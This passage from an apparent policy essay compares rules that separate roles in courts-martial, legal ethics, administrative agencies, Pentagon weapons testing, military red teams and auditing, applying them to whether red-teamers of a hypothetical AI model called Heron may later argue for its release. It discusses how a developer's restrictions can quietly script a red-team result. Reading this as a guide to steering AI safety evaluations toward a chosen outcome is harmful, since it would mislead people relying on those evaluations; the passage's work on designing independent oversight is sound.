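Prosecutors got a separate chain of command much later, in 2021, when Congress created Offices of Special Trial Counsel to decide whether to prosecute serious offences such as murder, sexual assault and domestic violence. Commanders had made those decisions before, and some service members distrusted them. The U.S. Code's *Policies with Respect to Special Trial Counsel* requires each office to be independent of the chains of command of both the victim and the accused. Commanders may give their views, but these don't bind the prosecutor. The head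 of each office reports directly to the civilian secretary of the service.

That design keeps local commanders from influencing prosecutions but does not protect the head of the office from the secretary. In December 2023 the Army's secretary dismissed the first head of its office, shortly after learning of an email he had written ten years earlier. He was leading a regional defence office when he wrote it, and it disparaged the military's response to sexual assault at the time. In *Ensuring Office of the Special Trial Counsel Prosecutorial Independence* (2025), the Military Justice Review Panel took no view on whether he deserved dismissal, but found no sign that the secretary had followed any procedure. It also found that the law on unlawful influence did not stop a secretary from giving a chief prosecutor a lower performance rating because of his decisions in particular cases. Article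 37(b) did not prevent this, because it protects lawyers who represent a "person" and prosecutors represent the government.

The panel recommended a hearing before any dismissal and asked Congress to consider having the chief prosecutors report to each service's senior lawyer instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth disbanded the panel the same year. According to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026), he has since ordered a review of military justice by a new panel that will report to him, whereas the old one reported to Congress.

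The prosecutor was dismissed over an opinion he had expressed in his previous role. He had broken no rule about changing sides, since he had left defence work years earlier and the email concerned none of his cases. If assessors and release defenders rotate as military lawyers do, they will want to know that they won't lose one role because of what they wrote in the previous one.

### Former clients, former judges and former officials

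Civilian lawyers follow a longer set of rules. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted with changes. The Military Justice Review Panel notes that the armed services also took their own conduct rules from the Model Rules.

Under Rule 1.9, a lawyer who has represented a client may not later represent someone with opposing interests in the same or a "substantially related" matter unless the former client consents in writing. Matters are substantially related if they involve the same transaction or dispute, or if the lawyer would normally have learned confidential facts in the first that would help her new client in the second. For example, the official comment explains that a lawyer who obtained environmental permits for a shopping centre may not later help neighbours oppose its rezoning on environmental grounds, but may defend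 one of its tenants against eviction for unpaid rent. The comment also recognises that information can become outdated, and that a lawyer who often handled one type of problem for a client may later represent someone else against that client in a separate problem of the same type.

This is a workable way to define a matter when cases overlap. Heron and its successor would be one matter if they shared the safeguards the tester had examined, and separate matters if the company had replaced those safeguards. The test would work less well for general knowledge of how the developer builds safeguards. Rule 1.9 usually lets lawyers use this kind of knowledge.

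The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.10 extends one lawyer's conflict to everyone in her firm, on the assumption that colleagues share secrets and loyalties. Since 2009, the rule has let a firm avoid this by screening a lawyer who brings a conflict from a previous firm. The firm must screen her from the case promptly, give her no share of the fee from it, and tell her former client about the screen in writing. Screening does not have this effect if the conflict arose from her work at the current firm. The client can also waive the conflict.

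Rule 1.11 covers lawyers who move between government and private practice. A former government lawyer may not represent a client in a matter in which she took part "personally and substantially" as an official, unless the agency consents in writing. Her new firm may still take the matter if it screens her and notifies the agency. The rule is meant to stop officials from using public power to benefit a future client, but according to its comment, too strict a bar would make it hard for the government to recruit good lawyers. The rule therefore limits "matter" to disputes, applications, contracts and the like that involve particular parties. A former official who wrote a general regulation may advise companies on it, subject to any separate waiting periods for former officials.

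Rule 1.12 covers former judges, arbitrators and mediators, and is the nearest civilian equivalent to the first sentence of Article 27(a)(2). Someone who took part personally and substantially in a matter as a neutral may not represent anyone in it later unless all the parties consent in writing. Again, the rest of her firm may take the case if she is screened from it. More parties must consent than under the military rule because both sides relied on her neutrality. If outside assessors owed the same duty to the developer and the public, the developer alone could not release them from it.

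Rules 1.11 and 1.12 also apply before someone changes jobs. A government lawyer or a judge may not negotiate for a job with a party, or a party's lawyer, in a matter she is handling. A judge's law clerk may negotiate, but only after telling the judge. These restrictions directly address the problem of the patent examiners, who favoured their future employers while still in office.

These rules mainly protect secrets and loyalty, which is why consent lifts most of them. Bar authorities can discipline a lawyer who breaks them, and a court can remove her from the case. But the introduction to the Model Rules says that a breach does not necessarily justify removal, and warns that opponents may invoke the rules as a tactic. Removing a lawyer in the middle of a case also hurts her present client, who may have done nothing wrong.

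### Testifying to facts and arguing a side

Under Rule 3.7, a lawyer may not act as advocate at a trial in which she is likely to be a necessary witness. This is the combination closest to a tester who defends a release. Combining the roles confuses listeners about which one she is speaking in. It is also unfair to the opponent, because cross-examining the other side's lawyer is awkward and jurors may give her testimony extra weight.

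The rule against a lawyer being both advocate and witness in the same trial has three exceptions. She may do both if her testimony concerns something nobody disputes, if it concerns the legal services in the case and what they cost, or if removing her would cause her client substantial hardship. Her client's consent isn't enough, since the rule also protects the court and the other side. A court that enforces the rule normally makes her give up the advocate's role, but she can still testify.

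Rule 3.4(e) places the reverse restriction on advocates. A lawyer at trial may not claim personal knowledge of disputed facts unless she is testifying, or give her personal opinion of a witness's credibility or the justice of her cause. She can say that the evidence shows the brakes failed, but not that she inspected them herself and is sure of it, because nobody could cross-examine her on the inspection.

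The law of evidence distinguishes expert witnesses from ordinary ones. An ordinary witness reports what she perceived, while an expert may also give an opinion if she has the right knowledge and applies reliable methods to sufficient facts. A red-team leader who says "We attacked the safeguards for three weeks and got through eleven times" is giving ordinary testimony. If she adds "A skilled attacker would probably need more than a month to get through again", she is giving an expert opinion, and a questioner can ask for the method behind it. She has not yet argued for release, even though the second statement is an opinion. "The remaining risk is acceptable" goes beyond both kinds of testimony, because it depends on how much danger the company and the public should tolerate.

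Some legislatures bar more combinations of roles. Alaska's code for its state military forces copies much of Article 27 but, according to PocketLaw's *Detail of trial counsel and defense counsel*, also bars witnesses from prosecuting the case. A witness may defend the accused only if the accused expressly asks.

Rule 3.7 places little burden on a law firm because it usually disqualifies only the lawyer who testifies, and a colleague may argue the case instead. The firm keeps both the case and her knowledge. Her testimony also benefits, because opponents can question her on it without having to argue against her as well. Of the rules discussed here, this one gives the best reason not to worry that a separated tester would take her knowledge away with her.

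### Experts who change sides

Courts are more lenient with an expert who switches sides than with a lawyer who does. In *Koch Refining Co. v. Jennifer L. Boudreaux MV* (1996), a federal appeals court applied a two-part test. The party that first hired the expert must show that it reasonably believed it had a confidential relationship with him and that it actually gave him confidential information. Courts often also weigh the public interest, including whether the other side could find a comparable expert. The party that first hired the expert can waive the objection, but if it objects successfully, the judge excludes him.

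The first party has to prove both parts. A short telephone call about fees and availability normally isn't enough, nor is a technical document that the other side will receive anyway. Courts say they treat experts more leniently because an expert is a source of information for the court and owes no advocate's loyalty to the party who pays him.

England's Court of Appeal took this reasoning further in *Harmony Shipping v. Saudi Europe Line* (1979). A handwriting expert had advised one side about a disputed document and later advised the other without realising it was the same case. The court held that the second side could compel him to testify, because no party owns a witness. He still had to keep the first side's privileged communications confidential, but his opinion of the handwriting was available to both sides.

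The test therefore protects secrets, and for the most part does not address whether changing sides has altered the expert's opinion. It would bar nobody inside Heron's developer, because the red-team leader's confidential information already belongs to the company she would be defending. It would matter more for an outside tester who has seen the internal systems of two competing developers.

### Judges with a past in the case

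Lawyers and experts can take sides because somebody else decides the case. The rules are stricter when someone who was involved in a case later decides it.

As district attorney of Philadelphia, Ronald Castille personally approved his office's request for the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly thirty years later, when Castille was chief justice of Pennsylvania, a lower court stayed Williams's execution after finding that the trial prosecutor had withheld evidence from the defence. The state asked Castille's court to intervene, and Williams asked Castille to step aside. According to Justia's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), Castille refused without explanation, joined the decision to reinstate the death sentence, and retired two weeks later.

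Ronald Castille was the district attorney when his office prosecuted Terrance Williams for murder, and he later helped decide Williams's case as Pennsylvania's chief justice. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that his participation violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. A judge may not sit in a case if he had "significant, personal involvement" as a prosecutor in one of its critical decisions, because the risk of bias is too great. The standard is objective, so Williams did not have to prove that Castille was actually biased. According to the syllabus printed by FindLaw, Castille's involvement was significant because the state could not have sought a death sentence without his authorisation.

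Five justices agreed and three dissented. The majority thought that a judge might unknowingly defend his earlier decision, and might rely more on his memory of the case than on the arguments in front of him. In dissent, Chief Justice Roberts argued that Castille had not prejudged the question before him, since approving a death-penalty request decades ago is different from deciding whether someone else hid evidence. Roberts's objection has some force, but it would require courts to work out which questions a person had privately settled long ago, which nobody can check reliably.

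The Court set aside the judgment even though Castille was one of several judges and his vote may not have changed the result. It reasoned that one judge can influence the others in confidential discussions that nobody can later reconstruct. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* called the new rule narrow, because it covers a former prosecutor's part in a critical decision and leaves most other overlaps to statutes such as the federal disqualification law that applied to Bahlul's judge.

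*Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) shows a limit of the constitutional rule. Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor and then planned a further hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. He argued that the same people could not fairly do both. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that the board's members were honest and required the doctor to show that, on a realistic view of human psychology, combining the roles created too great a risk of prejudgment. It noted that judges issue arrest warrants on preliminary evidence and then preside at the trial, and that someone who finds enough evidence to proceed can still conclude later that the charge fails.

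The difference is that, before deciding, the board had gathered facts under a duty to be fair, whereas Castille had committed one party to a position against another. On this reasoning, the author of Heron's risk report would be a worse choice to approve the release than the head of capability testing, because the author has already argued for the release. But Withrow doesn't show that the head of testing would be a good choice, because the Court decided only what the Constitution forbids and left legislatures free to demand more.

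### Agencies, and the exemption for licences

Congress had already demanded more of federal agencies in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Section 554(d) of title 5 applies when a statute requires an agency to decide a dispute on a formal record after a hearing. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a "factually related" one, or advise on the decision, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The hearing judge may not report to anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency, and may not consult anyone privately about a disputed fact.

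Under the exception for witnesses and counsel, an agency can still use what its investigator knows, but she has to present it openly, where the other side can respond. The law forbids only the private conversation with the decision-maker afterwards. If Heron's developer copied this rule, the red-team leader could present her findings and answer questions at a recorded meeting, but she could not stay behind to tell the executive what she would do.

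A court can set aside a decision made in breach of section 554(d) and send the case back, although it may let the decision stand if the error was harmless. In *Grolier v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), the hearing judge had earlier advised one of the agency's commissioners while the agency was investigating the same company. A federal appeals court held that the prohibition could apply to him and sent the case back for the agency to determine how closely he had been involved. The statute has no provision for consent, though a party that objects too late may lose the right to raise the issue.

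Section 554(d) has three exemptions. It does not apply to certain disputes over the rates and practices of public utilities and carriers. It does not bind agency heads, so commissioners may vote to open a case and later decide it, as in Withrow. It also does not apply when an agency decides on an application for an initial licence.

Releasing a model resembles getting a licence more than being punished, so licensing law may be the closer guide in public law. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to separate the staff who examine a licence application from the people who decide on it, and the examining staff may advise the deciders privately. The Attorney General's 1947 manual on the act explains that such applications are often much like rule-making, in which the agency applies technical knowledge and policy and nobody is accused of wrongdoing. Keeping the engineers who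 studied a reactor design away from the people deciding on it could make the decision worse.

However, the exemption assumes that the examiners work for the government and that the applicant is a separate party. A developer that tests its own model and approves its own release is applicant, examiner and licensing authority at once. It can argue that decision-makers need expert advice, but it lacks the separation between applicant and examiner that makes private advice tolerable.

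The exemption also covers only the first licence, so the separation applies again when an agency holds a formal hearing on revoking or suspending a licence. This makes sense as protection for licence holders, who may lose an existing business. It does less for people whom a wrongly licensed product might injure, because for them the first approval may be the more dangerous decision. Anyone borrowing from section 554(d) to protect the public from Heron would have to separate the roles at the first approval, where the statute allows them to be combined.

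Under the Food and Drug Administration's regulation, 21 CFR 10.55, separation begins when the agency publishes notice of a formal hearing. Until then, its staff may generally discuss a product freely. After the notice, the centre responsible for the product becomes a party. The centre's staff investigate and argue its position, and the commissioner's office decides. The two may not otherwise communicate about the matter until the decision, and the agency's lawyers are divided in the same way. The commissioner may assign named people from the centre to advise his office instead, but he must make the assignment in writing, on the public file, and by the time the separation begins.

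Under the regulation, the remedy for a forbidden conversation is mainly disclosure. Whoever receives an improper letter must file it and send it to every participant. After an improper oral conversation, someone must write a memorandum, the people involved should if possible be available for cross-examination, and the other side may answer with its own evidence. This remedy takes less work than starting again with a new decision-maker, but it depends on somebody admitting the conversation took place.

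### The rules compared

| Rule | Combination it addresses | Main interest | Does consent lift it? | Remedy for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27(a)(2), first sentence | Neutral in a court-martial, then counsel in the same case | Open mind in the neutral role; public confidence | Only to let the person defend, at the accused's express request | Judge removes counsel; an appeals court may reverse |
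| Article 27(a)(2), second sentence | Counsel for one side, then the other | Secrets and loyalty | The statute provides for none | Same |
| Model Rule 1.9 | Lawyer for a client, then against him in a related matter | Secrets and loyalty | Yes, the former client's | Discipline; possible removal from the case |
| Model Rule 1.10 | A conflicted lawyer's colleagues take the matter | Secrets and loyalty | Yes; a screen can also suffice for a conflict from a previous firm | Discipline; possible removal of the firm |
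| Model Rule 1.11 | Official in a matter, then private lawyer in it | Honest use of office; the government's secrets | Yes, the agency's; a screen frees the firm | Discipline; possible removal |
| Model Rule 1.12 | Judge or mediator, then lawyer in the same matter | Open mind; public confidence | Yes, if all parties agree; a screen frees the firm | Discipline; possible removal |
| Model Rule 3.7 | Advocate and necessary witness at one trial | Clear evidence; fairness to the opponent | The client's consent is not enough | Lawyer gives up the advocate's role and may testify |
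| Test for side-switching experts | Expert for one party, then its opponent | Secrets | Yes, the first party's | Judge excludes the expert |
| *Williams v. Pennsylvania* | Prosecutor in a critical decision, then judge | Open mind; public confidence | The Court did not rest its rule on consent | Court sets the judgment aside, even if the vote did not decide it |
| *Withrow v. Larkin* | Investigator, then decider on the same board | Open mind | Not needed, because the combination is lawful by itself | None without proof of a special risk of bias |
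| 5 U.S.C. 554(d) | Investigator or prosecutor, then adviser on the decision | Open mind | The statute provides for none; initial licences are exempt | Court sets the decision aside and sends the case back |
| 21 CFR 10.55 | Product centre argues a case and privately advises the commissioner | Open mind; a complete public record | No, but the commissioner may reassign named staff in writing beforehand | Disclosure, cross-examination and rebuttal |

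## Keeping attackers and testers independent of the programme: military practice

Article 27 bars certain people from changing sides within a court-martial. When the same armed forces test weapons, they rely much less on such bans than on controlling whom testers report to and who sees the results.

### Who tests a new weapon

While building a weapon, engineers run developmental tests to find out whether it meets its specification. Operational testing comes later, and Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines it as field testing under realistic combat conditions to determine whether typical military users could fight effectively with the weapon. A missile can pass every developmental test and still fail when a tired crew has to operate it in the rain.

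Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee this later testing across the Pentagon. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces the decision to scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. The President appoints a civilian as director, with the Senate's consent, based on fitness for the job and regardless of party. The President can dismiss the director but must tell Congress why.

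Until 1993 the statute had the director report to the Secretary of Defense personally, without anyone reviewing the report first. Congress deleted that provision, then in 1994 gave the director the right to take views directly to the Secretary or the deputy secretary without anyone's approval. Under the current text, in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the director also advises the two under secretaries who run weapons buying and research, but the director and staff are independent of those officials and of everyone else in the department responsible for acquisition. The director can send observers to any operational test and see any record the job requires.

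The director sends an annual report to Congress and the Secretary at the same time, by 31 January. If the report is classified or otherwise restricted, Congress must also get an unrestricted version. The armed services may comment, and their comments go in an appendix.

Each major weapon also gets its own report. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, formerly section 2399, the director must approve the operational test plan in writing before testing starts. After testing, the report gives the director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees in Congress receive the report exactly as the Secretary received it, along with any comments the Secretary wants to add. The Pentagon can't make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production, the small early batches, until the committees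 have the report.

The Pentagon can put a weapon into full production even if the director's report judges it ineffective, but only after the committees have received the report. It can decide to use the weapon, or make money available to buy it, before then, but the director must then send the report as soon as practicable. Under an equivalent of the full-production rule at Heron's developer, the board would receive the red-team report in the same words as the executive did. The executive could attach a reply but could not approve the release until the board had both.

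This arrangement also uses the tester's judgment without making her defend the release. Besides listing hits and misses, she gives an expert opinion on whether the weapon is "effective and suitable for combat". Other people argue about whether it is worth its price, or worth fielding with known defects because a war is coming.

### The contractor bar

Section 4171 also bars anyone employed by the contractor for a major weapon from helping conduct the operational test that the weapon must complete before full production. The only exception is work that the Secretary plans for the contractor's employees to do in combat. If company mechanics will maintain a drone at the front, they may maintain it during the test, because the test would be less realistic without them.

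A separate provision bars the director from hiring anyone to advise on testing a system if that person took part in developing, producing or testing it for one of the armed services or another defence contractor. The director can waive this bar by stating in writing that enough has been done to keep the adviser impartial. The Pentagon's inspector general must review each waiver and assess it in a semi-annual report. Publishing these assessments is probably a better check than forbidding waivers, since a strict bar in a small field tempts people to define "took part" narrowly.

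The law also bars contractors who helped develop, produce or test a system from any part in setting the criteria for its evaluation. The director can waive the bar on advisers but not this one. Contractors whose only involvement was testing for the federal government are exempt. Congress thus treated a company that had built the system as a greater threat to the criteria than one that had only tested it for the government.

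The rule on test personnel depends on a person's current employer. An engineer who left the contractor last month could help run the test, but an accountant who still works there could not. The rule on advisers depends on what someone has done, with no time limit. A developer drafting rules for Heron would need both kinds. A list of current reporting lines would not identify an engineer who built Heron's safeguards in January and joined the red team in March.

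Section 139, which creates the director, and section 4171 both keep people with a stake in a weapon out of its testing, but neither restricts moves in the other direction. A government tester could finish the operational test of a radar and then join the office that argues for buying it. General laws on former officials may limit a move to the contractor, but they apply to officials of all kinds and are not specific to testers.

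### When the office lost most of its staff

In a memo of 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the director's office (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one member of the senior civil service, and ordered its contractor support to end within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

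At the time, 106 of the office's 126 authorised civilian positions were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office has since recovered a little, to 45 positions in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The director's oversight list stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for four years, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

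Only part of that fall came from the cuts. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the remaining staff told the auditors that they each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and the auditors noted a gap in electronic warfare. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the database.

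GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Much of GAO's evidence about risk comes from interviews with the office's own staff, who have an interest in a larger office. GAO identified no weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office had missed. But such a defect might take years to appear, and with fewer testers, it is less likely that anyone would record it.

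The cuts also lowered the office's rank. Warren's letter, quoting the auditors, says the office's senior civilians had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, and that the services took it more seriously as a result. Testers' formal independence from military leaders is less useful if those leaders don't respond to them.

None of this required changing the director's reporting line. The statute already entitled the director to sufficient staff, but the Secretary controlled the budget request and judged what was sufficient. In December 2025 Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the director's work and confirmed that the director may hire federally funded research centres. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in August 2026 that the department was still not meeting these requirements.

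By then the director's annual reports had disappeared from the public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives the official reason as a fear that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to compile the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. Critics saw an attempt to avoid scrutiny. The security concern is plausible, but many of the reports had been public for years, so adversaries could easily have copies already. Section 139 requires an unrestricted version for Congress but does not expressly require a public web page, so the two sides disagree about what Congress intended.

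A developer that lets Heron's red team go directly to the board should therefore also decide who sets the team's budget and who can hide its work. It should also decide whether the executive responsible for the release being tested has a say in either matter.

### A different route for software

The December 2025 law also created another pathway for testing weapons, which may be closer to how AI developers work. According to PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, the pathway covers programmes that the Secretary designates and new programmes for software and certain hardware. These programmes are exempt from the initial operational test that other major weapons must complete, and the director can't require them to get approval before testing.

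In return, the director gets unrestricted access to all the raw test data and evaluates it throughout the programme's life. The armed service plans the tests, and the data can include results from the companies that developed the system, with independent validation "if needed". Continuous evaluation makes sense for software that changes every few weeks, because one large test at the end would cover a version that is soon replaced.

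However, the director can no longer insist on a particular test beforehand. If the service never tries an attack, the raw data won't show whether it would have worked. Heron's equivalent would be an outside evaluator who can read every log from the company's red team but can't ask for another week of attacks. She would find it easier to notice that a summary was misleading than that a test was missing.

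### Where red teams belong

Operational testers check whether a weapon works. Military red teams play the enemy or challenge a commander's plan. No statute comparable to sections 139 and 4171 governs red teams in general, and most advice on them comes from reports and handbooks.

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed red teaming in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It used "red team" broadly, to cover surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates, and advisers who offer judgment from outside the normal process. It warned that a red team can fail by becoming so close to the organisation that it loses its independence, or so distant that decision-makers ignore it. A team can also lose decision-makers' trust by leaking its findings. The board therefore wanted senior leaders to protect the team, and the team to work closely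 with the people whose plans it was attacking.

A red team needs detailed access to the plan, or it will attack a version that nobody intends to use. It also needs protection from the planners' power over its members' careers. A separate reporting line helps protect the team but can make access harder to get, since planners may be reluctant to share drafts with people who report straight to their boss.

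The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Command Red Team* (Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, 2016) describes small teams that help a commander's staff question its assumptions. It distinguishes them from "red cells", which imitate the enemy. It favours giving the team access to the commander or the chief of staff, so that a head of planning can't filter what it reports. The team may have permanent members or borrow people from elsewhere in the staff, and it works alongside the planners while the plan is still changing. The note is guidance and does not bind commanders.

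The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) concentrates on techniques for individuals and small groups to test an argument, such as listing its assumptions and looking for other explanations of the evidence. It treats red teaming as an independent service to an "end user", the person who makes the decision. The 2013 edition had more advice on assembling a formal team. Since the 2021 handbook encourages staff to use these methods in their ordinary work, barring those staff from other roles afterwards would make little sense.

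None of the three documents appears to limit what a red-team member may do next or to set a fixed term for everyone. Military officers usually change posts every two or three years anyway, so a permanent red team loses members through ordinary reassignment. This rotation brings in people with new perspectives and spreads the habit of questioning plans through the rest of the force. But an officer on the team also knows she will soon need another post, perhaps from someone whose plan she has criticised.

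For Heron, borrowing an engineer from the safeguards group for two weeks of red-teaming would follow the military's general approach. She would know where to look, but she would then return to colleagues whose work she had just broken. The handbook's recommendation of access to the commander does not address that problem.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command, then responsible for developing new ways for the services to fight together, ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge. Congress had ordered the exercise, which cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people in a mix of computer simulation and live operations. The American side, Blue, was to test new concepts against a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf.

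Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded that enemy. He expected Blue to listen to his electronic communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When he concluded an attack was coming, he struck first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise.

According to Van Riper's later account, the controllers then told his forces to leave air-defence equipment where Blue could destroy it, and did not let them fire on some of the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He found that the controllers were also giving his subordinates instructions that overrode his own, so he stopped commanding and stayed on as an adviser. He objected in a report to the command and in an email that soon reached the press, arguing that the exercise could not validate the concepts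 because its organisers had already decided how it would end.

The organisers had a reasonable explanation for restoring the fleet. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters that leaving Blue out of action after the first day would have wasted the remaining thirteen days. General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, said that Van Riper was free to act in some parts of the exercise but constrained in others because thousands of live troops had to complete scheduled training. Kernan's deputy denied that anyone had rigged the result.

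These explanations are better reasons for constraining the exercise than for trusting its conclusions. A live parachute drop may well have to go ahead on schedule even if the enemy would have prevented it, but its success is then little evidence that the drop would survive a real enemy. Kernan had told reporters before the exercise that the opposing side would have free play and could win. The command's final report later acknowledged that the controllers had restricted the opposing force so much that the end state was scripted, which ensured a Blue victory.

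Van Riper was personally about as independent as a red-team leader can be. He had retired, needed no promotion from Joint Forces Command, and felt free to criticise it in writing. But he couldn't control the rules of play. The command had developed the concepts, ran the exercise that tested them and wrote the report on the results. Banning him from later defending the concepts would have changed nothing, because he had no wish to defend them.

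A company can do the same to Heron's red team without any bad intent. Suppose an attack succeeds on the first day, and the engineers switch off the feature it used so that the remaining tests can continue. That is sensible, but whoever writes the final report has to state that the attack worked and whether the released model will have the feature. If the company also rules out attacks that take more than an hour, the team's later failures are evidence only about short attacks. The writer should list such restrictions beside the results, and the red-team leader should be able to add her own account if she disagrees.

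### The 1976 Team B exercise

Van Riper's hosts constrained how he could play. In 1976 the organisers of an intelligence review influenced its outcome by choosing who took part.

Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the CIA's annual estimates understated the Soviet nuclear threat, and proposed that outsiders examine the same evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the idea in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it. Government analysts formed Team A. The outsiders, known as Team B, worked in three panels that covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.

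The panel on strategic objectives, chaired by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, caused most of the controversy. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives: An Alternate View* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers chose members known to take a more sombre view of the threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel concluded that the agencies had relied too much on counting weapons and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It believed the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win such a war.

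A Senate intelligence subcommittee reviewed the episode in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). It accepted that competing analysis could be useful, but found that the panel represented only one part of expert opinion, so its makeup had largely predetermined the result. Leaks to the press, which began before the end of 1976, also made the exercise less useful. Some senators on the committee added separate views, including Malcolm Wallop, who thought the review had been unfair to Team B.

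Pipes defended the selection ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986). He argued that Team A already represented the prevailing view, so a balanced Team B would have defeated the purpose of seeing how strong a case the other side could make. His panel could also point to American estimates from the 1960s, which had repeatedly underpredicted how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

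Pipes's argument holds for an adversary but not for a judge. A red team is useful even if it is determined to find holes in Heron, because anyone can check whether a break-in works. The panel's claims about Soviet intentions were much harder to check. When it found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed an advanced system for detecting submarines, it suggested that American intelligence might have missed one. Reasoning like that needs a judge who did not choose the team for its opinions.

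Several people connected with the panel later argued its position in public. Pipes and Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official who advised the panel, were among the founders of the Committee on the Present Danger, which was launched in November 1976 to campaign for a stronger defence. Pipes later joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff. The advocates already held these views when they were appointed, so a ban on later advocacy would probably not have changed their findings, but it might have stopped them from using the authority of a secret official review to promote their views in public.

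### How far the military limits later roles

The military documents mostly suggest that armed forces protect a tester's reporting line and her access to evidence but, unlike the courts, rarely restrict which roles she takes on next. Article 27 does impose such a restriction within the armed forces, but it governs trials.

The weapons laws do bar some combinations of roles. Section 4171 keeps contractors out of testing, and section 139 limits the director to an advisory role in developmental testing. Otherwise, a director who had helped run the early tests would have to judge a design she had helped correct. But section 139 does not cover work the director did before taking office. Carroll Quade was the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation when Hegseth appointed him in May 2025 to perform the director's duties. He did so until Amy Henninger took office in March 2026, according to DOT&E's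 *Directors, Past & Present*. Section 139 did not require him to step aside from programmes whose testing he had dealt with at the Navy.

There are good reasons for this leniency. An official who receives the results of a weapon test can order another one, while a court-martial can imprison the defendant, who has a right to object to the people judging him. The armed forces also want people with testing experience to move into other jobs. A programme manager who once ran operational tests is more likely to fix a fault before the testers find it, and barring her from the job would waste what she learned.

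A reporting line does not remove a tester's interest in pleasing whoever may hire her next, which is the drawback that the patent and credit-rating studies measured.

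## Setting how long a bar lasts and whom it covers: auditing and public office

Auditors and government officials often go on to work for organisations they used to check, so the law in both fields restricts the move. The rules differ in when a waiting period starts, who has to wait, what they may do in the meantime and who can exempt them.

### An auditor who joins her client

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 206 bars an audit firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller, chief accounting officer or equivalent used to work for the firm and took part "in any capacity" in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began.

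The bar applies to the audit firm, not to the auditor who changes jobs. She can legally take the job and the company can legally hire her, but the company must then find another audit firm. The firm would lose a client and the company might have to change auditors in the middle of a year, so both have a reason to make her wait. The drawback is that a company could get rid of a strict audit firm by hiring one of its staff, though only into one of a few top posts. Under a similar rule for AI testing, if only two or three outside organisations were able to test Heron, losing one of them for a year might do more harm than the conflict of interest would.

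The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the detailed rules in 2003. According to the law firm Olshan's summary, *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, the wait applies to the lead partner, the "concurring" partner who reviews the lead partner's work, and any other team member who provided more than ten hours of audit services in an annual audit period. An hours threshold is easier to apply than the military courts' test of how deeply a lawyer became involved, because time sheets record the hours. It is also cruder, because it could miss someone who designed the most important attack on Heron in an afternoon.

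*The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reprints the international code for accountants for members of ACCA, a British accountancy body. The code associates an auditor's move to a client with two of its five threats, familiarity and intimidation, because her former colleagues may trust her too readily or hesitate to challenge her. She also knows what they usually check, which is presumably why the code suggests changing the audit plan. If she becomes a director, officer or influential finance employee of the client, the firm must cut its remaining ties with her. It may pay her only what fixed arrangements already entitle her to, the sum must not be material to the firm, and she may no longer take part in the firm's business.

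The code also makes key audit partners wait before taking such posts at a "public interest entity", a category that includes listed companies. acts.co.za's *Auditing Profession Act, 2005* (2005) reprints the rule from an older edition of the code. The client must first issue audited accounts that cover at least twelve months and that the partner had no part in auditing. The wait therefore ends once someone else has completed an audit, which may be a better measure than a fixed length of time. Heron's developer could similarly make a tester wait until another team had tested a model from start to finish.

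### Staying on, and arguing the client's case

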